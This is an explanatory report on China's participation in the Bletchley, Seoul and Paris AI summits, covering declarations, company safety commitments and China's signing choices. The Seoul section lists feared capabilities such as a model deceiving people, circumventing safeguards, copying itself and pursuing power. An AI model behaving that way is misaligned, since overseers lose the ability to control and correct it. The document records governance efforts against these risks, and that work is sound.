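# China at the AI Safety Summits: Seoul 2024 and Paris 2025

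## What are the AI summits, and how did China come to take part?

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, technology companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Meetings followed in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). China joined the governments' declaration at Bletchley Park, signed none of the government statements in Seoul, and signed the final statement in Paris. The way the summits work and the terms on which China first attended partly explain this uneven record.

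### How the summits work

The AI summit series has no treaty or permanent organisation behind it. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo that drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, describes the arrangement as improvised. The host government decides whom to invite and sets the agenda, and no secretariat carries the work from one summit to the next. China therefore has no automatic right to attend and needs an invitation from each host.

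The summits still offer Beijing something that other forums don't. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, the groups of mostly rich democracies where much other AI diplomacy takes place. Velasco and colleagues also argue that no other forum deals specifically with the most capable AI systems.

Leaders and ministers meet in separate sessions and issue separate documents. At Bletchley Park, every invited government sent a representative to the ministerial day on 1 November, and all of them agreed on one text. A smaller group of leaders met on 2 November and agreed on another. So a government can attend a summit and endorse one document without taking part in the other.

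None of these documents is legally binding. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes states' international commitments on AI as "soft law", meaning undertakings without legal force. In the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November, for example, governments "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", but they set up no inspections or penalties. A government that signs up takes on little legal obligation, but it joins particular other governments in politically accepting a description of the problem.

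AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, came out of Bletchley Park and recur throughout the later summits. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the British one a week before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) argued that AI companies were the only ones testing their models, that they should not be "marking their own homework", and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gives the British institute's mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The United States announced its own institute at the time of the summit. Britain has since renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

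Yi Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was an early supporter of the idea. Yi chaired a roundtable at Bletchley Park and, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, used the closing remarks to say that every country should have such an institute and that the institutes should form a network. Yi was speaking as chair of a discussion, so the remark is poor evidence of government policy. China did not present its own counterpart until Paris, fifteen months later.

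### The dispute over inviting China

Foreign Secretary James Cleverly announced the invitation in September 2023, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* (2023) records. The timing was awkward because news had recently broken that a parliamentary researcher had been arrested on suspicion of spying for China. Cleverly argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations.

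An MP then asked what assessment the government had made of the invitation's effect on national security. In the reply, which the UK Parliament published under the heading *China* (2023), ministers said that inviting China was in the national interest because frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) could help people carry out biological or cyber-attacks, and these risks were "inherently international". The reply did not include the assessment the MP had asked about. The AI minister, Viscount Camrose, said in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that it would not be safe to have one Chinese method of ensuring safety and another for the rest of the world.

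Opposition to the invitation came mainly from Sunak's own party. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reports that the former prime minister asked Sunak to withdraw it. Truss argued that Beijing regards AI as "a means of state control" and had already used technology to oppress millions of people. In her view, the security concerns that led Britain to remove the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network should also have ruled out inviting China to the summit. She added that no reasonable person would expect China to keep to anything agreed there. Another former party leader, Iain Duncan Smith, said that the government's stance "smells of appeasement" and that engagement made Britain look weak.

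Not all of Beijing's critics opposed inviting China. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who wanted a harder line on China, told Forrest and Devlin that the invitation was "broadly good news". He accepted that China might watch what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but thought it wrong to shut the country out before the conversation had begun.

Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) gave another reason for inviting China, one that ministers had stressed less: China already had detailed AI regulations and had deployed AI widely, so it had experience with both the rules and the dangers. It acknowledged that the invitation might look contradictory, because the UK government had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge".

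Truss's point about compliance was weaker than it looked, because the Bletchley Declaration contained very little that a country could clearly break. The worry about letting Chinese officials into discussions of sensitive technology was more serious, and the government had partly accepted it. Forrest and Devlin reported on 26 October, a week before the summit, that Britain would not invite Chinese officials to the second day, which it was keeping for "like-minded" countries.

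It was also unclear whether China would attend. Two days before the summit opened, Chatham House noted that China seemed to be leaving itself room to withdraw late after the United States tightened export controls on advanced AI chips. Sunak admitted that he was not completely certain either.

### What China did at Bletchley Park

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. The official programme, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), reserved part of the opening session for "nations at the frontier of AI development". Wu spoke in that session and shared the stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. Wu said China was willing to talk to all sides about regulating AI, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023).

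Other parts of the speech were less accommodating. Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, reports that Wu defended the open release of AI models, which some in the West had begun to doubt because anyone can misuse a powerful model once it is public. Wu also said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took this to refer to the American chip controls. That is an outsider's inference, but a plausible one, because the United States had tightened those controls only two weeks earlier.

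Later that day China joined the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries, including the United States, and the European Union. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, is mostly about frontier AI. The governments agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through deliberate misuse or because people fail to control them, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They said the developers of these models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. Their own agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies in proportion to them, though they added that these policies might differ between countries.

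On the second day Sunak brought together a smaller group of governments and companies, which agreed that new models need testing before and after release for dangers to national security and society. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but neither China nor any Chinese company. Governments planned to build up their own capacity to test, work towards common methods, and share results with other countries where it was safe to do so. The text describes the partners for this work as governments "with aligned interests and relevant capabilities", a description that would have fitted China poorly.

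The two governments gave different impressions of whether Wu attended the second day. Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants, and Wu appeared in neither the official handshakes nor the group photograph. But the Chinese science ministry said on 3 November that he had been present, as Reuters reported in *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* (2023). When asked why Wu had not appeared in public, the ministry referred the question to the British organisers. The British government would not say which countries had taken part.

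Both accounts can be true, because Sunak's session was not the only one on 2 November. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises several roundtables from that day, and Forrest and Devlin had reported beforehand that the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, would lead ministerial meetings alongside Sunak's smaller gathering. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from another Washington think tank, likewise describes China as invited only to the ministerial part. Wu most likely sat in a ministerial session while the leaders met elsewhere. Reuters, however, described the meeting Wu attended as "top-level", and neither government publicly settled the matter.

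Why China did not back the testing agreement is just as uncertain. The science ministry declined to tell Reuters. Reuters mentioned speculation that Britain had kept China out of public view because China did not support the agreement, but Britain had planned a second day without China at least a week earlier, which makes this less likely to be the main reason. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden said during the summit that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions of like-minded countries. There is no public evidence that Britain offered China the chance to join the agreement on the same terms as the others, so it is hard to call China's absence from the text a refusal.

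China did support another result of the second day, a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. All the countries present backed the report, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The same summary attributes the plan for testing models only to "a number of countries", and China was not one of them.

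In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that both those who opposed inviting China and those who said Britain would never get an agreement with it had been wrong. The Declaration disproved the prediction that there would be no agreement, but it did not resolve Truss's doubt about what China would do afterwards. Specialists who spoke to Henshall were similarly divided. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed out that Washington and Moscow had cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons without being on good terms. Drexel replied, in effect, that American diplomats find that China constantly puts such shared problems second to its wider rivalry with the United States.

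### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit and one day after the new American chip controls. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), Wu's delegation promoted the initiative at the summit and pressed for developing countries to have a larger role in governing AI.

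In the official English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs proposes that all countries, whatever their size or "social system", should have equal rights to develop and use AI. Those who supply AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws, and nobody should use AI to interfere in another state's internal affairs. Developing countries should get assistance and a greater voice. China also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The text names no country, but Chatham House read that passage as alluding to American policy.

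In the Initiative, China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" about setting up an international institution to govern AI. It does not propose a design for the institution or say that the UN should have sole authority, so the wording is more cautious than summaries sometimes suggest.

The Initiative also contains a good deal about safety, and here it is close to the Bletchley Declaration. In both texts, governments want AI to serve people, favour managing it according to risk, support testing, and worry about misuse, bias and privacy. They also leave room for national differences and promise to help developing countries. The texts differ mostly in what they include.

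| Subject | Bletchley Declaration | Global AI Governance Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Frontier AI, with possible catastrophic harm | AI in general, with no separate treatment of frontier AI |
| Human control | Concern that control of advanced models may fail | AI should always remain under human control |
| Sovereignty | No mention | Respect for other states' sovereignty and laws |
| Access to AI | Help for developing countries to build capacity | The same, plus equal rights to develop AI, open-source sharing and no supply barriers |
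| Human rights | Several explicit references | No use of the term; "rights and interests of humanity" instead |
| Military AI | No mention | Prudence, especially by major countries |
| Where to cooperate | Existing forums, further summits and a research network | Broad consensus among states, with UN discussions on a new institution |

China could join the Declaration without giving up any of this, because nothing in the Declaration contradicts the Initiative. The Declaration also allows for different national approaches, which suited Beijing well. But it met none of China's distinctive demands, above all those on chips and supply chains.

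The testing agreement is harder to judge because a selected group made it, which is at least close to what the Initiative opposes. But the Initiative specifically opposes groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and an agreement to test models for danger does not obviously do that.

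## What did China do, and decline to do, in Seoul?

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. As at Bletchley Park, China was invited only to the ministers' meeting. A Chinese delegation attended but did not join the statement the other governments adopted there. No Chinese official appears to have explained the decision publicly. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed a set of safety promises that the hosts had gathered from AI developers.

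| Document | Date | Who agreed to it | China's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | No invitation to the session |
| Seoul Statement of Intent (annex on AI safety institutes) | 21 May | The same leaders | No invitation to the session |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 companies | Zhipu AI signed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Attended, did not join |

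### The leaders' session, 21 May

President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired the leaders' session by video link. *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (Nam, 2024) reports from a briefing at the South Korean president's office that the hosts had invited the leaders of the G7 countries, Singapore and Australia, and the heads of the UN, the EU and the OECD. China was not on the list, although Beijing had recently confirmed that it would send a "ranking official" to the ministers' session.

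In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the leaders treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals and backed the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. They wanted cooperation on AI to "protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights", language Beijing would have found hard to accept. Beijing would have had no trouble with other parts, such as the passage welcoming a UN General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. China had co-sponsored that resolution, according to *AI Safety in China* (2025), an annual review by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety.

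The annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), had more practical consequences. In it, the same leaders set out how their AI safety institutes might work together by sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring safety incidents, and building tests jointly. They also mentioned "research security", which generally means protecting research from theft and misuse. They wanted a network "among key partners", and one starting point was the testing agreement from the second day at Bletchley Park, which also did not include China. CSIS considered this the point when the safety institute grew from an idea into an international effort, since Japan, South Korea and Canada had by then announced their own institutes.

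### The ministers' session, 22 May

The ministers met in person at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul, hosted by the South Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, and his British counterpart, Michelle Donelan. The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted* reports that 21 delegations attended, along with 22 people from companies, universities and civil society. China was one of the 21. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists it among 19 governments present, which together with the European Commission and the UN make 21. It also lists two discussions that day, the first on strengthening AI safety and the second on sustainability and resilience, covering energy use, jobs and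 disinformation.

No public record of the Seoul meeting appears to name the head of the Chinese delegation or report any of its remarks, so what China said in either discussion is unknown. At Bletchley Park, by contrast, a named vice minister had spoken in the opening session. The UK government's closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, says that China took part in person and "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety", but reveals almost nothing about its position. *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (Yang, 2024), published in the state newspaper China Daily, listed the governments behind the leaders' Declaration and reported Zhipu's signature, but mentioned neither the Chinese delegation nor the statement China had not joined.

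The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the official list of participants, includes 20 governments. All of them except China joined the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Eight countries that were not on the list also joined: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. The hosts were evidently willing to accept support from governments that had not taken part, so a scheduling problem is unlikely to be the reason China did not join.

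China did not sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement, although the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* says that Chinese representatives and companies "signed ministerial and business statements". The statement's list of countries does not include China, and two news reports from the same day agree. Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, wrote that China had been involved in the talks but did not sign, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China attended the meetings but did not join the agreements. The Foundation may have been misled by the number 28. Some Korean coverage gave that figure for Seoul by counting the EU as a country, and 28 countries, including China, had backed the Bletchley Declaration. The Foundation was partly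 right about companies, because Zhipu signed a business statement.

China again declined to sign a non-binding declaration at a separate Seoul summit on military AI in September 2024, as Fortune reported in *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

### What China would have been signing

The central idea of the Ministerial Statement is a threshold for severe risk, the point at which a frontier model would be severely dangerous without safeguards. Ministers identified two kinds of capability that could pose such risks. A model might meaningfully help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards, or copying itself without permission.

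The signatories planned to identify thresholds with companies, researchers and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the French summit, but they did not set any in Seoul. British ministers presented this as the first agreement among countries to develop shared thresholds, which is fair, though the countries agreed only to try. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted that the statement lacked specifics.

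Ministers also recognised that they had a role in managing the risks of frontier models in their own countries and in promoting credible outside evaluations of them. They intended to share test data and work out common testing guidelines through their safety institutes "or other relevant institutions". The rest of the statement covers innovation and inclusivity, including low-power chips, access to AI resources for small companies, and help for developing countries. Little of that conflicts with what China had asked for in its Global AI Governance Initiative.

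The ministers went a step beyond the Bletchley Declaration by starting to describe what would count as "too dangerous" and setting a date for saying more.

### Why China did not sign

Every explanation on offer is an inference, and some are much weaker than others.

China didn't join the leaders' Declaration or its annex because it wasn't invited to that session. Its limited invitation can't explain its absence from the Ministerial Statement, since China had the same kind of invitation at Bletchley Park and joined the ministers' text there.

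Beijing may have objected to the Ministerial Statement because others had already shaped it. The ministers built on priorities from the first day, when China was absent, and the Global AI Governance Initiative shows how much Beijing dislikes exclusive groups. However, 17 of the 27 countries that joined the statement, including India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had no part in the leaders' Declaration either. No drafting history is public, so nobody outside the governments can tell whether China saw the text early or asked for changes.

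Objections to the wording on values would be a good reason to stay out of the leaders' Declaration, but the ministers' text does not contain the phrase "democratic values". It does refer to human rights and fundamental freedoms, as did the Bletchley Declaration, which China accepted.

There is better evidence for the preference for the UN, because Chinese diplomats had stated it officially eight days earlier. On 14 May, Chinese and American officials met in Geneva for their first intergovernmental talks on AI, which followed from a meeting between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden the previous November. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, and Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council led the American side. According to the Chinese summary, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs,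 China wanted the UN to play the leading role in governing AI and objected sternly to American restrictions on its AI industry. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and added that the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China.

China's preference for the UN helps to explain why it might have been lukewarm about the summits in general, but not why it joined the Bletchley Declaration in November and stayed out in Seoul in May. The Seoul ministers cited a Security Council resolution on weapons and praised "multilateral discussion", but gave the UN no particular role in governing AI, which could well have displeased Beijing. However, the Bletchley Declaration had not put the UN in charge either, and China's preference was already public when it joined.

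The change most likely happened because the text had become more demanding. Governments were now talking about thresholds, outside evaluation of models developed at home, and joint work through safety institutes. This placed almost no burden on Rwanda or Chile, but China had companies building advanced models. It would also have been helping to define dangerous capabilities in a group organised mostly by the United States and its allies. China probably did not reject the underlying worries. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a framework that, according to Concordia AI, discussed biological and cyber misuse and loss of control. On this reading, Beijing was concerned about who would define the thresholds and test the models. But the evidence is circumstantial, and it fits about as well with the possibility that the delegation had no authority to agree to a new text in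 time.

China and the United States did not hold a second round of talks after Geneva, though Concordia AI connects that meeting to a November 2024 agreement that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a two-year freeze, which the two countries' presidents promised to end in May 2026 by agreeing to a new dialogue.

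### Chinese participants outside the government

Three Chinese organisations are on the British list: the Chinese Academy of Sciences (the state's main research body), the technology company Tencent, and Concordia AI. Only Concordia AI's contribution seems to be public. Brian Tse, its founder and chief executive, spoke in the ministers' discussion of safety, and Concordia AI published a lightly edited transcript.

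Tse argued that the future of AI was so uncertain, and the stakes so high, that governments should act before they had proof of harm. He proposed that they first agree on red lines, meaning risks that the international community would not tolerate. He cited as examples the Bletchley Declaration and a recent meeting in Beijing, where Yoshua Bengio and other scientists had agreed on five red lines covering autonomous replication, the pursuit of power, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Next, an international network should keep testing models for early signs that they were approaching a red line. Finally, countries should prepare their responses in advance, so that crossing a threshold would trigger further safety research and closer human oversight until developers could show that the system was safe. He also asked for particular support to help poorer countries cope with such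 risks.

Much of this resembles what ministers adopted that day. Two of the scientists' five red lines, on deception and autonomous replication, reappear almost word for word among the capabilities that ministers thought could pose severe risks. The clearest difference is over who should do the testing. The leaders had just endorsed a network of "key partners", while Tse wanted one that covered the main centres of frontier AI worldwide. He told the ministers that China already had suitable testers. The published transcript gives as examples the government-backed think tank China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and two state-backed laboratories, the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of AI.

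Tse's remarks show that a Chinese participant could argue for thresholds and international testing in front of the ministers, and publish the speech afterwards. He was speaking for a private organisation, so they are not evidence of the Chinese government's views.

### The companies' promises

The day before the ministers met, Zhipu AI accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were firmer than the promises its government would decline to join. The commitments are voluntary but fairly precise. Companies promised to assess the risks of their models before release and, where appropriate, during training. They would set thresholds at which a risk becomes "intolerable", decide beforehand what to do if a model reached one, and not develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework covering these points in time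 for the Paris summit.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories, which included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. There is no record of whether it asked Beijing for permission. China Daily reported the signature without any sign of disapproval, so it probably did not embarrass Beijing. Tencent sent someone to the ministers' session but did not sign.

01.AI and MiniMax, a developer backed by Alibaba and Tencent, joined after Seoul. MLex (2025) reported on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, that the British government had added MiniMax to the list.

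In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance of China announced that 17 Chinese companies had agreed to a separate, domestic set of promises, its Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The companies included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, as well as all three that signed the Seoul text. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found the two sets of promises strikingly similar. Both involve red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm), openness about what models can and cannot do, and internal structures for safety.

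The domestic version reached far more of the industry but is looser on frontier risks, at least in the part that deals with them directly. In AGORA's English text, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*, the companies promise to "vigorously advance" research on frontier safety, assess dangers in areas such as AI agents and robots, and share their findings. These commitments are much easier to keep than a promise to hold back a model. Concordia AI also pointed out that the Seoul signatories had the Paris summit as a deadline, while the Chinese commitments had no timetable.

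The three Chinese signatories missed the Paris deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), published that November, found that Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had still not published safety frameworks. The failure was not limited to Chinese companies, since eight of the 20 signatories had published nothing by then. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria and found many of the commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. Still, even a vague framework gives critics something to hold a company to, and the Chinese signatories had not published one.

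Chinese developers do answer to their own regulators. Concordia AI explains that regulators get access to public chatbots before release and must approve them. But those checks mostly cover political content, discrimination and similar domestic concerns. They do not replace a company's public account of when it would stop building or releasing a model.

The count of missing frameworks dates from November 2025, and any of the three companies may have published one since. The question has become more pressing for Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that the company's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it independently, so the developer cannot withdraw it if a serious danger turns up after release.

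## What did China sign in Paris, and why did the United States and the United Kingdom refuse?

China agreed to take part in the Paris summit before it attended the one in Seoul. Xi Jinping and President Emmanuel Macron issued a joint statement on AI in early May 2024, during Xi's state visit to France. *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that China was willing to join the summit France would host in 2025 and to help prepare it. China in turn invited France to the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai that China also uses for diplomacy.

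### The road to Paris

The full Chinese text of that agreement, in Kankanews' *中华人民共和国和法兰西共和国关于人工智能和全球治理的联合声明* (2024), resembles parts of the later Paris Statement. The two presidents welcomed the Bletchley Declaration and wanted cooperation on AI to build on work at the United Nations. They called for help for developing countries, protection for linguistic diversity and attention to the effects of AI on jobs. They also mentioned respect for sovereignty and for fundamental rights in the same sentence. The agreement came two weeks before China did not join the Seoul Ministerial Statement, so China's signature in Paris is poor evidence that Beijing changed its mind about the summits after Seoul. The two governments cited the 2024 agreement again when Macron visited China in December 2025, in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement Between the People’s Republic of China and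 the French Republic* (2025).

France also wanted a different kind of summit. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* notes the name change from "safety" to "action" and describes Macron's message as one of optimism and opportunity. France, with India as co-chair, hosted more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had limited its summit to about 100 people from 30. France also announced commitments to invest more than €109 billion in French AI. Frontier risks were now one subject among many, alongside jobs, culture, energy and access for poorer countries.

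On 21 January 2025, three weeks before the summit, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of China's most senior leaders, spoke about AI risk in unusually strong terms. He was answering a question after his speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025), he warned that "disorderly competition" between countries over AI would become a "gray rhino", meaning a highly likely but neglected danger. He compared safety measures to the brakes of a car, since a driver who doubts the brakes will not dare to accelerate. He also wanted the UN to play the central role in governing AI, as he said it had done for nuclear safety and biosecurity.

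Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) identifies this as the first time a Chinese leader had applied either phrase to international AI competition. It adds that officials seldom call a specific risk a gray rhino, and that earlier uses of the term in finance accompanied government action. Ding's warning also suited Beijing, which blames US export controls for much of the competition. He said only that China would not engage in "excessive" competition, which still allows a good deal of it.

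### Zhang Guoqing in Paris

China's delegate in Paris was Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and a member of the Politburo, the 24 officials at the top of the Communist Party. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *President Xi Jinping’s Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council* (2025) that he was attending as Xi's special representative at the host's invitation. Concordia AI calls this a significant elevation from Bletchley Park, where China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister.

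The invitations explain some of the difference. Britain had excluded China from its leaders' session, while France invited China to a gathering of heads of state and government, where a vice minister would have looked out of place. Beijing also had reasons to please Macron that had little to do with AI. And Zhang was junior to Ding, who heads the party's commission on science and technology and did not attend.

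Zhang spoke on 10 February. Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) reports that he presented the Global AI Governance Initiative as China's contribution and asked other countries, in broad terms, to use AI for good, cooperate on innovation, share the benefits more widely, and improve global governance. He also invited software developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month and, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025), invited all parties to the World AI Conference. Xinhua's account mentions no specific danger from AI and no proposal for dealing with one, which makes it much blander than Ding's answer in Davos.

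According to the Chinese account, Zhang and Macron talked mostly about relations between their countries when they met the same day. Macron thanked Xi for sending a special representative. He also reaffirmed France's "strategic autonomy", its policy of making foreign policy decisions independently of Washington, and said he was willing to strengthen dialogue with China.

That evening Vice President JD Vance left the official dinner at the Élysée Palace just before Zhang spoke, according to Worldcrunch. The apparent snub did not single out China, since the next day Vance also left the summit before Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave the speech that followed his own.

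### What the Statement gave China

The full text of the Paris Statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) is six paragraphs long and obliges its signatories to do very little. Much of it matches what China had been asking for.

In the first paragraph, governments agree that countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies" and support open AI models "in compliance with countries frameworks". China had called for open-source sharing in its own Initiative, and the subject had come to favor Beijing. In January, the Chinese startup DeepSeek had made a reasoning model freely available, and Nvidia's share price fell 17% (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). The reference to national frameworks let Beijing support open models abroad while regulating them as it likes at home.

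The signatories then stress the "need and urgency" of narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. They list the UN General Assembly's resolutions first among existing international work on AI. One of those was a Chinese resolution on this kind of assistance, which more than 140 countries supported in July 2024, according to Cao (2025) in *China pursues AI development benefiting all*. But the signatories also acknowledge the work of the OECD and the G7, to which China does not belong.

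The passage on the UN is probably the most useful one for Beijing. Governments reaffirmed their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both of which the UN General Assembly had already endorsed in the Global Digital Compact. This gave the UN a clearer role than either the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul Ministerial Statement had.

In the last paragraph, the signatories look forward to following up on their commitments at several "next AI milestones", including the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum in Thailand and the AI for Good summit. By signing, dozens of governments, including every EU member state, treated a Chinese conference as part of the international calendar, though this gave it no authority over anyone.

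The Statement leaves out some of what China wanted. It does not mention China's Initiative, and it contains nothing about export controls, supply chains or "exclusive groups", the complaints that set the Initiative apart from Western texts.

### What it cost

The signatories' description of the AI they hope to see as "human rights based" surprised people. They also call for respect for human rights law and gender equality. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), called China's signature a "surprise move" for a country with its human rights record.

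The phrase "human rights-based" should have been less surprising, because China had already accepted references to human rights at Bletchley Park and to fundamental rights in the agreement with Macron. The new phrase goes further by making human rights the basis for AI rather than one consideration, but it describes an aspiration and creates no enforceable duty. Beijing also did not hide the phrase from readers at home and abroad, since China Daily (2025) repeated it in its report of the signing.

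The Statement also praises the Seoul summit, whose government statements China had not signed. The signatories "commend the role" of Bletchley Park and Seoul in advancing cooperation on safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". China could easily accept this wording because it had attended both summits, and a government can commend a meeting without adopting its documents.

More important, the Paris Statement contains no severe-risk thresholds, no duty to test models and no mention of chemical or biological weapons. In Seoul, ministers had hoped to have proposals for such thresholds ready by the French summit. The statement's paragraph on trust and safety promises only to "keep addressing" the risks to information integrity and to continue work on transparency. If Beijing did not sign in Seoul because it disliked the idea of others defining thresholds, that objection did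 not apply in Paris.

Almost all of this was settled before Zhang arrived. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft that circulated in Brussels on 7 February, already mentions the UN bodies and the World AI Conference and includes the human rights language. The only substantive change afterwards was to one sentence, where a claim to have worked towards "a mapping" of AI governance was replaced by a vaguer note about discussions in other forums. The draft also has a footnote limiting the Statement to civil uses of AI, so it avoided the military questions covered by a declaration that China had refused to sign the previous September. China may have influenced the wording during the preparations it had offered to join, but the governments involved have not published which of them requested what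 wording.

### How many signed?

Canada's list has 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union Commission, which makes 60 signatories. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. Late signatures probably explain the differences, since Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill of Reuters reported that the French presidency said on the day that more countries might still sign. Some reports also called all the signatories "countries", including the European Union and the African Union Commission.

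China is on every version of the list. Eight of the ten countries whose leaders had agreed to the Seoul Declaration without China are also on it, including Japan, Germany and Australia. The other two, the United States and the United Kingdom, are not.

### The British refusal

The British government gave a brief explanation and repeated it in the same words for months. On 11 February a Downing Street spokesman said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did too little to address "harder questions" about national security. Asked whether Britain was following Washington, he replied, "This isn't about the US," according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025).

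Two weeks later, Vallance (2025) repeated both objections in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written ministerial answer to Parliament, but added that Britain had agreed with much of the declaration. In July, Twycross (2025) repeated them in a letter to another member of the House of Lords and noted that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

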